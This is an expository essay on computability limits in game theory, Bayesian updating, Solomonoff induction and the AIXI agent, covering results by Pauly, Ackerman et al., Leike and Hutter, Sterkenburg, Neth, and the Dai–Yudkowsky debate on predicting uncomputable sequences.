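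Another way to guarantee best responses is to limit both players to finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory. Nachbar and Zame explain in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton then has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it, but if we therefore allow the players to be Turing machines, some of their strategies no longer have computable best responses.

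### Fixed points and the axioms they need

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. His proof relies on a fixed-point theorem. The standard one, by L. E. J. Brouwer, states that any continuous function from a square to itself maps at least one point to itself, and the same holds in higher dimensions.

A function of real numbers is computable if a program can estimate its value to any precision from good enough approximations to the input. Every computable function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point. If some fraction is a fixed point, then that fixed point is computable, since all fractions are. If not, a program can determine for each fraction whether the function moves it up or down, and close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval.

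A computable function from the square to itself need not have a computable fixed point. In 1963, V. P. Orevkov constructed a function that a program can apply to every computable point of the square, and that moves all of them. In 1985, Günter Baigger gave a version that is computable on the whole square. His function has fixed points by Brouwer's theorem, but none of them is computable. Dargaj and Simonsen mention a similar result in economics, Richter and Wong's proof that an exchange economy can have only computable components and still have no computable competitive equilibrium.

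Reverse mathematics studies which axioms a theorem needs. It starts from a weak base system, RCA₀, whose axioms guarantee the existence of roughly those sets that a program can compute from sets already given. Brouwer's theorem cannot be proved in RCA₀, but it is equivalent over RCA₀ to weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path.

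The sets A and B show why programs can't always find such a path. Each string of length n lists answers to whether each of the first n numbers is in A or B, and the string belongs to the tree if running each program for n steps doesn't reveal a wrong answer. A program can check whether a string is in the tree, and the tree contains strings of every length. But an infinite path would separate A from B, which no program can do, so no infinite path is computable.

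A theory that uses Brouwer's theorem must therefore admit some uncomputable objects, but they can be fairly weak. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that every computable infinite tree of this kind has a limit-computable path that would not let a machine solve the halting problem. Leo Harrington showed that adding weak König's lemma to the base system yields no new theorems that are purely about whole numbers. A mathematician who uses uncomputable fixed points to prove such a theorem could therefore, in principle, prove it without them. Reflective oracles also depend on fixed points, though of a different kind of function.

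### Equilibria of finite games

Finite games avoid Baigger's difficulty. If the payoffs are computable real numbers, the game always has an equilibrium in which every probability is computable. This is because the statement that every game of a given size has an equilibrium uses only addition, multiplication and comparisons of real numbers. Alfred Tarski's work implies that any such statement that is true for the real numbers is still true when only computable ones are allowed.

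But no single program can find an equilibrium for every game from approximations to its payoffs. *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) shows that this is impossible even for games with one player and two options, where either option is acceptable in a tie. A program that keeps reading digits until it finds which payoff is larger will never stop if the payoffs are equal. A program that chooses after reading a thousand digits of each may choose wrongly, because the payoffs may first differ in the next digit.

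With two players, a further difficulty is that tiny changes in the payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and the second pays the first an amount a if both pick heads, b if both pick tails, and nothing otherwise. When a and b are positive, the only equilibrium has each player choosing heads with probability b/(a + b). If a is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and b is three times as large, this probability is 3/4, and if we swap the two amounts, it is 1/4. A program given only that both amounts are within 10⁻⁹⁹ of zero cannot compute even a rough answer. Pauly proves that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is exactly as hard as carrying out finitely many divisions of this kind, where any answer will do if the divisor is zero.

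Crook and Pauly extend the analysis to more players, for whom two rounds of such divisions are enough. A program can therefore find the equilibrium whenever there is only one. It can find an equilibrium of every game if it may erase its answer and start again, and the size of the game limits the number of restarts. Coin flips also help to a limited extent. One kind of randomised program detects its own wrong guesses, but we can't compute a lower limit on its chance of success. Another has a known minimum chance of success, but it may fail by ceasing to produce output, which an observer can't distinguish from a long delay.

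If the payoffs are whole numbers, programs can find equilibria, but probably not quickly. For two players, the problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so a fast method would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are hard.

Crook and Pauly argue that computability matters more in game theory than elsewhere in mathematics, because an equilibrium is supposed to result from the players' own reasoning. If each player can work out his part, together they have computed the equilibrium. This argument is good when the theory is meant as advice to players, but weaker when an economist uses an equilibrium to describe where a population ends up by trial and error. A computable adjustment process could approach an equilibrium at an unknown rate, so nobody could ever tell how close it was.

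### Beliefs that no program can update

An agent updates its beliefs using conditional probabilities. If the evidence has positive probability, the conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities, and a program that can estimate both can estimate the ratio. An exact measurement of a continuous quantity, such as a length, usually has probability zero, so the ratio would be 0/0. Statisticians instead take a limit over narrower and narrower ranges around the measured value. This limit can be uncomputable even if every probability used in it is computable.

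*Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simple example, which we restate using Ω. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be a computable sequence of fractions rising towards Ω. Draw x uniformly between 0 and 1. If x is above 1/2, draw y uniformly between a₁ and 1; if x is between 1/4 and 1/2, draw y uniformly between a₂ and 1; and so on. A program can estimate any probability for the pair to within 2⁻ⁿ using only the first n fractions, because x falls below 2⁻ⁿ with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. But as x approaches 0, the distribution of y approaches the uniform distribution between Ω and 1, which no program can estimate.

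No agent would ever observe x = 0 exactly, but *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) gives a computable distribution for a pair of numbers in which the difficulty can't be avoided. The conditional distribution of one number given the other encodes the halting problem, and every program that tries to compute it is wrong for a set of observations with positive probability.

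A simpler case shows how this can happen. A machine picks program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, displays n, flips a hidden coin, and then runs the program. A lamp stays dark until the program halts, then flashes red if the coin landed heads and green if it landed tails. Given the lamp's complete record, the probability of heads is 1 after a red flash, 0 after a green one, and 1/2 if the lamp stays dark forever. Suppose another program, the estimator, could estimate this probability from the record. If program n never halts, the estimator would have to output a figure near 1/2 after reading finitely many dark steps. It could not do so if a flash was still to come, because the figure would then be wrong. Its outputs would therefore reveal which programs never halt.

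An agent watching the lamp can easily update from moment to moment. Until the lamp flashes, the probability of heads given what the agent has seen is exactly 1/2. But the agent can't compute whether that probability will ever change.

Measurement noise makes the updated probability computable again. Suppose the record is a single real number u, with one digit for each step, and the agent receives y = u + e, where e is an independent random error with a bounded, computable density, such as a bell curve. Bayes' rule then weights each possible u by the density of the error at y − u. The updated probability is a ratio of two averages that a program can estimate, with a positive denominator. A flash at step 1,000 changes only the thousandth digit of u, which the noise hides, so it hardly affects the answer. But the noise also means that the agent learns less about the coin. As the noise is reduced,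 the agent's answer approaches the exact one, but no program can determine in general how little noise is enough.

Ackerman and colleagues also show that noise does more than make conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the observation. They construct a case in which the exact conditional probabilities already vary smoothly and are still uncomputable. In a probabilistic programming language, a user describes a random process and asks for conditional probabilities. The result implies that no such language can have an inference method that works for every process a user can describe, though methods exist for large classes of them.

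### Settling for nearly optimal

The usual remedy is to accept a strategy within some ε of the best. In Rabin's game this works if player II may flip coins. With the set G described above, suppose player I names a number up to 2²⁰ and player II picks j at random from 0 to 2²⁰ − 1. The sum is below 2²¹, and G contains at most 21 numbers up to that size, so player II loses with a probability of at most about 1 in 50,000. She can make this probability as small as she likes by picking from a wider range. Coin flips help here because almost every reply wins, but they can't help a program compute a function with only one right value for each input.

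In a finite game, a program can round each payoff to a fraction within ε/2 of it and find an equilibrium of the rounded game. No player can then gain more than ε in the original game by departing from this equilibrium. The computation can still take too long, since finding approximate equilibria is also PPAD-complete if ε is part of the input.

A choice that costs the player who makes it at most ε may cost another player much more. Suppose one player's two options pay him 0 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while the other player gets nothing from the first option and 1,000 from the second. If he must choose optimally, he takes the second option and she gets 1,000, but if he only has to come within ε of the optimum, and ε is at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he can take the first and leave her with nothing.

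Approximation can also change what the theory predicts. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, they defect in every round of every exact equilibrium. But suppose each cooperates until the other defects. Either player can then gain at most 1 point, by defecting in the last round, which raises his average payoff per round by 0.01. Cooperation in every round is therefore an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.01. Roy Radner studied this effect in 1980, and many economists consider its prediction more realistic than the exact one. But the prediction depends on the size of ε, which the theory does not determine.

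Even with a large ε, a computable ε-optimal strategy doesn't always exist. Against the examiner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, computable players fall short of the best long-run average by at least 2 points out of 3. Leike and Hutter showed that relaxing AIXI to ε-optimality gives an agent that is limit-computable but still not computable.

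## How far from computable are the ideal predictor and the ideal agent?

AIXI is uncomputable for two separate reasons. It predicts with a universal prior whose values no program can estimate, and it then has to pick the exact best action, which can be even harder. We can study the prior by itself in a simpler task, guessing the next bit of a sequence.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to treat the sequence as the output of a randomly chosen program, and Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970. The programs run on a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time and never erases anything. If we feed coin flips to a universal monotone machine U, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

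M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾.

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more output. A program doesn't count if a shorter beginning of it already makes U print x. The length of p in bits is l(p), so a 90-bit program contributes 1,024 times as much as a 100-bit one. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that the lost probability has a natural interpretation and regards it as a technical necessity.

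M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν. To see why, take a monotone machine V that turns coin flips into output with the distribution ν. U can imitate V if its program starts with a certain string of c bits. For each program p that makes V print x, there is then a program c bits longer that makes U print x, so

M(x) ≥ Σ 2⁻ᶜ⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ = 2⁻ᶜ · ν(x).

Suppose a program of L bits prints an infinite sequence. M gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability it gives the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most L times, however long the sequence runs. Dominance also limits M's total logarithmic loss. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data instead come from a computable random process, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

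### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published an argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He held that such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but no rule can do both.

For any program that names the next bit, the diagonal argument gives a computable sequence that defeats it. The argument also works if the predictor gives probabilities that a program can estimate. At each step, we estimate the probability of 1 to within 1/8, and make the next bit 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above 5/8. M eventually predicts every computable sequence with near certainty, so no program can estimate M's probabilities to within 1/8.

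Averaging all computable predictors would give a universal predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence, but no program can list exactly those programs that always finish. Levin's framework avoids this problem by also admitting programs that get stuck. A program can list all monotone machines, so it can approximate M(x) from below, as with Ω, by adding 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ whenever a program p finishes printing x. M itself belongs to the class of semimeasures that it dominates.

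The diagonal argument also applies to M's predictions, because a prediction is a ratio. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approach these predictions from below. Suppose a program could. We could then write 1s until its rising estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, which must happen because the sequence 111... is computable. We would then write a 0 and repeat the process. This would produce a computable sequence in which M infinitely often gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, which dominance rules out.

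M's predictions are therefore limit-computable, but not computable in any stronger sense. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method doesn't avoid Putnam's argument, because the argument also works for machines with a halting oracle. At every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a predictor that succeeds on all the sequences of that level lies outside that level.

Sterkenburg asks why we should prefer M to the plain average of all computable predictors, which loses no probability, if the ideal predictor may be uncomputable anyway. One answer is that the obvious way to compute that average requires determining which programs always finish, a second-level question, while M does not.

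### The definition of AIXI

AIXI replaces M with a mixture over environments that react to the agent's actions. This mixture is ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν, where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments and w(ν) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾, with K(ν) the length of the shortest program for ν. After a history h, AIXI takes the action a with the highest value Q(h, a), where

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r(e) + max_b Q(hae, b)].

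The sum runs over the percepts e that might follow, and ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability of e given the history and the action. The reward r(e) lies between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of a reward at the current step t; the weights for all steps have a finite sum. The last term is the value of the best action b after the history hae, which adds the new action and percept to h. We can calculate Q by ignoring all rewards after some step m, working backwards from there, and then letting m grow.

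The formula leads the agent to learn and explore without a separate rule for either. Suppose an agent has two rounds and considers two environments equally likely. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments. Lever B always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Pulling A twice gives a total of 1.2. Pulling B first gives an expected total of 1.3, because the agent can pull B again if it gives 1 and switch to A if it gives 0. The maximum inside the formula accounts for this later choice, so the agent tries B first even though A has the higher expected reward in the first round.

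*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. AIXI's mixture would give this environment a fixed weight w. As AIXI followed its policy, the reward it expected from continuing would fall close to zero. But the expected value of departing from the policy would always be at least w, so AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

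### Leike and Hutter's classification

In the table, a Δₙ problem is one that is both Σₙ and Πₙ. The limit-computable functions are Δ₂, and a machine with a halting oracle can compute the Δ₃ functions in the limit. An object is Σ₁-hard if a program with access to it could solve every Σ₁ problem, including the halting problem, and Π₂-hard if such a program could solve every Π₂ problem. A dash means that Leike and Hutter give no such bound.

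| Object | Upper bound | Lower bound for every universal machine | Lower bound for at least one universal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(x) | lower semicomputable | not estimable | – |
| M's predictions | limit-computable | not lower semicomputable | – |
| Normalised M and its predictions | limit-computable | not lower semicomputable | – |
| M counting only programs that print forever | Π₂ | – | not limit-computable |
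| Predictions from that version | Δ₃ | – | neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |
| AIXI | Δ₃ | not computable | Σ₁-hard |
| ε-optimal AIXI | limit-computable | – | Σ₁-hard for some ε |
| Iterative AIXI | Δ₄ | not computable | Π₂-hard |
| ε-optimal iterative AIXI | Δ₃ | – | Π₂-hard for some ε |

Normalised M divides the lost probability between the two possible next bits in proportion to their values under M. It predicts as well as M does, but a program can no longer approach it from below. The version that counts only programs that print forever is harder to compute, because "this program never stops printing" is a second-level statement. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with a specially built universal machine.

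The hardness result for ε-optimal AIXI also depends on a specially built machine, whose prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment in which the agent sees a number n and chooses between two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The second gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing percepts. An ordinary universal mixture gets a weight of 1/8, which is too small to change which action is better. The better action's value always exceeds the other's by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must solve the halting problem.

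### Why exact ties cost a level

A program can approximate the value of each action in the limit. If one action is better, the approximations eventually separate and stay in the same order. If the values are equal, the order of the approximations may keep changing forever, so a program that reports the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one. Detecting a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal numbers, even though either action is equally good when there is a tie.

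The difficulty caused by ties is clearest when the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never stops producing percepts. A program can then estimate every value, so an ε-optimal agent is computable, but the exactly optimal agent is in general only limit-computable. AIXI has to learn about its environment from the universal prior, which adds one level to both results.

An ε-optimal agent can ignore small differences in value between actions. For example, a program can keep its current action until another appears better by some fixed margin. Because its approximations of the actions' values converge, it changes its choice only finitely many times. If the margin is small enough and shrinks at each later step of the agent's life, the total loss stays below ε. Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate, so the agent's value can approach the optimum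 over time.

### Recursive and iterative value

Hutter originally defined the value of a policy by what is now called the iterative method. We fix a last step m, sum the total rewards of all histories that reach it, weighted by their probabilities, and then let m grow. This works if the environment is certain to continue forever. If it may stop, a history that ends before step m contributes nothing, so the agent loses credit even for rewards it has already received.

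Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no more rewards. The iterative agent takes the second action. An agent that follows the recursive formula given above takes the first, because that formula counts each reward when it arrives.

The recursive value is also easier to compute than the iterative value. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add to the total. The value is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approach from below, which makes it limit-computable. In the iterative version, looking further ahead adds rewards but also removes the histories that have ended, so the total can rise or fall. This puts both the exact and the ε-optimal agent one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

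The recursive definition still assumes that the end of the environment is worth the same as an endless run of zero rewards, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1. If we subtracted 1 from every reward, ending would become the best possible outcome. The shift makes no difference in an environment that is certain to continue.

### Is AIXI limit-computable?

Leike and Hutter write without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable. The table supports this for the iterative definition, the default in their first article on AIXI. Iterative AIXI is Π₂-hard for at least one universal machine, and no limit-computable agent can be Π₂-hard. Their later article repeats the claim but makes the recursive definition the default, and recursive AIXI is only known to be Σ₁-hard. That bound can't establish the claim, because the halting problem is also Σ₁-hard and is limit-computable.

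The later article also proves Π₂-hardness for a recursive agent, but that agent knows it is in one particular environment, which is not AIXI's universal mixture. The proof also requires the agent to favour a certain action in a tie. An agent that always took the other action would be just as optimal, but its choices would not help decide a Π₂ problem.

For some universal priors, we can prove the claim however the agent breaks ties. Let A′ and B′ be the sets A and B from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but defined for programs with a halting oracle. No limit-computable procedure can separate A′ from B′. Membership in either set is Σ₂, so for each n and each set there is a list of searches such that n belongs to the set exactly when at least one search never ends.

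An environment can show n to the agent and offer it two levers. The left lever starts a search chosen at random from the list for B′, and the right lever does the same with the list for A′. If the search ends, the agent receives 1 at every later step. Otherwise the environment stops. If n is in A′, every search on the list for B′ ends, so the left lever is certain to bring the reward and the right lever is not. If n is in B′, the reverse holds. Every optimal agent therefore separates A′ from B′ by choosing the left lever when n is in A′ and the right lever when n is in B′.

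To turn this into a result about AIXI, we mix the environment with an ordinary universal mixture and a copy of that mixture that swaps the two actions when n appears. We choose the probability of n so that seeing it gives the agent no evidence about which component it is in. Together, the universal mixture and its copy give both actions the same value, so they can't affect the choice. The combined prior is still universal because it gives the universal mixture positive weight. AIXI with this prior is not limit-computable.

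For other priors, the answer depends on how often exact ties occur. If they occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right choice for each, and AIXI would be limit-computable. Leike and Hutter leave open a similar question about ties in iterative AIXI.

### Should an ideal be limit-computable?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable, because the ideal is meant to guide practical research and an ordinary machine can't approach anything higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. They consider ε-optimal AIXI to meet this requirement.

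AIXI explores too little to learn the best behaviour in every computable environment, so Leike and Hutter also give a second limit-computable agent. It is based on Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough and otherwise acts like AIXI. Leike and Hutter replace BayesExp's exact choices with nearly optimal ones. With suitable discounting, the average gap between the resulting agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

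Requiring the exact ideal to be limit-computable seems too strict, since an agent that fails this requirement only because of ties may have a limit-computable substitute that earns almost the same reward. Limit computability also seems too weak to guarantee useful guidance. The parity of BB(n) is limit-computable, but a program's current guess for BB(100) gives us almost no information about the true parity.

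An approximation to M can be just as uninformative. Suppose the data x are the first 1,000 bits printed by a 100-bit program that needs 10²⁰ steps to print them, and that no other short program prints them. Until that program has printed all of x, the programs we have found that print x mostly list its bits, and the estimated probability of each next bit may be close to 1/2. When the program finishes printing x, it adds 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to our estimate of M(x), far more than all the earlier programs combined, and the prediction jumps to near certainty. No program can compute in general how long we must wait until such jumps are over, because M's predictions would then be estimable, which they are not.

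Sterkenburg argues that this undermines the idea that limit-computable predictors are attainable. Anyone who has to predict at a definite time needs a rule for when to stop improving the approximation. If the rule is computable, so is the predictor, which then fails by Putnam's argument, and nobody can follow a rule that isn't computable. Sterkenburg seems right about universal success, but a stopped approximation can still predict many sequences well, including every sequence whose program it has time to run.

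### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's method often faces two objections. The first is that M depends on the choice of universal machine, which looks arbitrary. Advocates can reply that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The second is that M is uncomputable, and they can reply that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the two replies conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge to one another.

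We can test this with a simple approximation. Suppose we set a deadline for each bit and count only the programs that have met every deadline so far. The resulting predictor is computable, because a machine can read only finitely many bits of program before a deadline. We can then build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which this predictor assigns the lower probability, so that it never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Some program prints this sequence, and a second predictor with late enough deadlines has time to run it. The second predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches 1, so the two keep differing by nearly 1/2 or more, although they use the same universal machine and the same data.

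The convergence theorem holds for M itself, but M is not a method that we can follow. If we use computable approximations instead, the theorem no longer protects us from an arbitrary choice of machine or deadline.

It is plausible that the weather will never produce a sequence designed to defeat a given predictor, but less plausible that an opponent who can study the predictor and profit from its mistakes won't. Ignoring such sequences on the grounds that nobody will meet them replaces a guarantee for all computable sequences with an assumption about which ones occur.

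A better reply gives up only part of the convergence. Suppose two predictors use the same deadlines but different universal machines, and each machine can run the other's programs in time. If some program prints the data within the deadlines, both predictors give it positive weight, so they converge on the correct bits and therefore on each other. This convergence is not guaranteed for sequences that take longer to compute, which may include a sequence built to make either predictor fail.

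The first horn of the dilemma is also less damaging than it seems, because convergence gives users of M less protection than the usual reply suggests. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M there are individual sequences on which their predictions never converge. The theorem guarantees convergence only with probability one, and only when a computable process generates the data. It also gives little protection early on, because if simulating one machine on the other takes 1,000 extra bits, the two priors can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on the same data.

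Others may accept the second horn and keep M as an ideal to approach, as Solomonoff did when he called it a "gold standard" for induction. Sterkenburg objects that researchers can learn almost nothing from this ideal about which predictor to use. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation to M. The aim of approximating M therefore rules out no computable predictor until we add reasons for preferring a particular machine and limits. He concludes that it is more useful to study those preferences directly, as assumptions about which patterns the data are likely to contain.

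## Does an agent with only computable hypotheses fail in an uncomputable world?

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable process produces the data. M averages only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, so if the world follows some other rule, every hypothesis in the mixture may be false. Whether a person who can imagine an uncomputable world has an advantage over M there depends on how we score predictions. M can never fall far behind a computable rival in the accuracy of its probabilities, but even a very simple rival can make more correct guesses than M, by a margin that grows without limit.

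### The exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the problem on a mailing list about logic. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that we have no grounds to assume that the universe is computable, so a universal prior should allow for an uncomputable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, replied that Solomonoff's method doesn't need this assumption because it aims to predict as well as any computable method. A person who reasons by computable steps about uncomputable physics is still carrying out a computation, so Solomonoff's mixture of computable predictors includes her predictions.

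Dai accepted this for pure prediction by a computable person, but asked what would happen if that person could extend her thinking with uncomputable physics. Abram Demski, whose remarks had started the discussion, added that Yudkowsky's argument also applies to other uncomputable mixtures, since they too do at least as well as every computable predictor, up to a constant. Over the next three weeks, Dai looked for games in which even a computable player beats M.

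### Why no computable predictor can get far ahead

The exact form of Yudkowsky's claim uses the log score. A predictor that gives probability p to the bit that occurs has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, so the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4, and zero for 1. The probabilities that a predictor P gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to P(x), so its total loss on x is log₂(1/P(x)) bits.

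Suppose P has weight 2⁻²⁰ in M. By dominance, M(x) ≥ 2⁻²⁰ · P(x), and taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + 20.

P can therefore never lead M by more than 20 bits, whatever produced the data, because the inequality holds for every string x. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) uses the same inequality to prove that M's probabilities converge to the true ones, but that proof also has to assume a computable source.

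The bound limits how far P can get ahead of M, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes M makes. M may fall behind, catch up and fall behind again. There is also no limit on how far M can get ahead of P. P only has to give a probability for each next bit, and the log score tests only those probabilities. A person may be certain that another 0 will come some day while giving it a tiny probability in every round, and the score doesn't test that certainty.

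*Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, confirms that no computable human can beat M's total log score by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe that favours the human. The post also warns that the proof needs care, partly because M is only a semimeasure.

### A signal that emits Ω

Suppose a signal from space emits the binary digits of Ω, and Alice, who has correctly identified it, competes with M. Her knowledge hardly helps her, because no program can compute all the digits. Since the digits are algorithmically random, there is a constant c such that, for every n, M gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2ᶜ⁻ⁿ. M's log loss on those digits is therefore at least n − c bits. Alice's loss is at most 20 bits lower than M's, so it is at least n − c − 20 bits, while a player who gives every digit probability 1/2 loses exactly n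 bits.

Cristian Calude and colleagues have computed the first 64 digits of one version of Ω. If the signal emits that version, Alice can predict those digits perfectly and get 64 bits ahead of the coin, but she can't extend her lead indefinitely.

M's probabilities for the digits of Ω need not approach 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik construct a random sequence and a universal M that gives the correct next digit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed share of all positions, however long the sequence runs. M must do worse than a fair coin at other positions, because its total score can't stay far ahead of the coin's. A theorem of Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman implies that the sequence is the halting probability of some universal machine.

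Hutter and Muchnik also construct a predictor W that does converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence with a computable source. W averages over fewer hypotheses than M, but they still include every computable probability distribution, so the log-score bound against computable predictors also holds for W.

Suppose a second signal repeats each digit of the first a moment later. Alice's log loss is about one bit for each digit of the first signal and zero for its copy. If her method has weight 2⁻²⁰, M's total loss is at most 1,020 bits on 1,000 digits and their copies, while a player who treats all 2,000 as coin flips loses 2,000 bits. M can therefore use the link between the signals even though none of its hypotheses computes Ω.

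### Three games

*Does Solomonoff always win?*, a follow-up post from 23 February 2011, compares three games. In the first, players state probabilities and receive log scores, so no computable player can outscore M by more than a constant.

In the second game, each player starts with one dollar and may bet any part of her money on the next bit at even odds. A player can turn probabilities into bets by dividing all her money between 0 and 1 in proportion to them. After a string x of n bits, she has 2ⁿ · P(x) dollars. By dominance, a player who bets with M always has at least 2⁻²⁰ times as much as a rival whose probabilities have weight 2⁻²⁰ in M. If the rival has 2³⁰ dollars, the player using M has at least 1,024. But if the rival has never bet and still has one dollar, the player using M is guaranteed only about a millionth of a dollar.

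The guarantee also depends on how she bets. If she believed M's probabilities and wanted to maximize her expected wealth, she would bet all her money on the likelier bit in each round, even at a probability of 0.51, and would lose everything the first time she was wrong.

In the third game, which Dai proposed in 2009, each player must guess 0 or 1. A player wins a dollar if right, loses a dollar if wrong, and may go into debt.

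### The sequence that always contradicts M

Let M's guess for the next bit be the one to which it gives the higher probability, or 0 in a tie. Exactly one infinite sequence has the opposite bit at every position. No program can print this sequence, because M would eventually predict any computable sequence correctly. But Dai imagined a being with a powerful enough oracle that produces it on purpose.

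M loses a dollar in every round. If one player always says 0 and another always says 1, one of them wins a dollar in each round and the other loses one, so at any time at least one of them has no overall loss. M gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. As Hutter and Muchnik point out for a nearly identical sequence, this makes the sequence algorithmically random, so half of its bits are 0s in the limit. Both simple players therefore average close to zero per round in the long run.

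M's log score on the same sequence is almost as good as any player can get. Let p be the probability that M gives to the bit that occurs. Since p is at most 1/2, M's loss in each round is one bit plus an excess of log₂(1/p) − 1, which is never negative. The player who always says 1/2 loses exactly one bit per round. If that player has weight 2⁻²⁰ in M, M's excesses can't add up to more than 20 bits, however long the game lasts. Each round in which p is 0.49 or less adds at least 0.029 bits, so there can be at most 686 such rounds. The same reasoning gives a finite limit for any other number below 1/2, so p approaches 1/2.

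M's probabilities thus come very close to 1/2, which expresses almost complete ignorance, as Yudkowsky had expected. M still gets every guess wrong because it must choose the more probable bit, even when that bit's probability is only 0.500001. The result does not depend on the logarithm. If we instead penalise each predictor by the square of the difference between 1 and the probability it gave to the actual bit, M's total penalty exceeds the coin's by at most about 10.4 over the whole infinite sequence.

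### Does the guessing game count against M?

Yudkowsky objected that an environment can defeat any decision process in this way, for example by placing ladies and tigers behind doors so that the process always opens the wrong one. He is right that every deterministic guesser has a sequence on which it is always wrong, and that on that sequence one of the two constant players does at least as well as chance. The game therefore gives no reason to replace M with another deterministic predictor. M has an advantage over computable predictors because it learns the sequences that defeat them.

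He also suggested that in non-adversarial environments, good probabilities should lead to good decisions. This is plausible for ordinary sources. For example, if each bit is independently 1 with probability 2/3, M's probability of a 1 converges to 2/3, and its guesses are eventually right about two-thirds of the time.

The 2011 post replies that the argument works only if hostile sequences are rare, and that we can't call them rare without a probability distribution over all possible worlds, including uncomputable ones. Nobody has such a distribution, and Dai opened the 2009 discussion by arguing that none can be fully universal. The reply seems correct. It is reasonable to assume that no being in our world can compute M and bet against it, but this is an assumption about the world, and the log-score bound holds without it.

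### Guessing at random

If the opponent must fix each bit before the agent flips a coin, randomising helps. The simplest way is to guess each bit with the probability that M gives it. On the sequence that contradicts M, the expected number of right guesses is then at most 7 below half the number of bits over the entire game. But when M's probabilities are accurate, this method can do worse than always guessing the likelier bit. If each bit is 1 with probability 2/3, it is right only 5/9 of the time, while always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time.

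Exponential weights, a standard method from online learning, does better. The agent keeps track of the total payoff G that each strategy on its list would have earned so far. In each round it randomly picks a strategy to follow, with probability proportional to w · e^(ηG). Here w is the strategy's initial weight, and η is a small number that determines how fast the agent shifts towards successful strategies.

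Let W be the sum of w · e^(ηG) over all strategies. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that in each round W grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), where g is the agent's expected payoff in that round. Since W starts at 1 or less, after N rounds ln W is at most η times the agent's total expected payoff, plus η²N/8. But W is also at least as large as the term for any one strategy, so ln W is at least ηG − ln(1/w). Combining the two gives

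regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηN/8.

With the best choice of η, the regret is at most √(N · ln(1/w)/2). For a strategy of weight w = 2⁻²⁰ over N = 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.105 and the regret is at most about 263.

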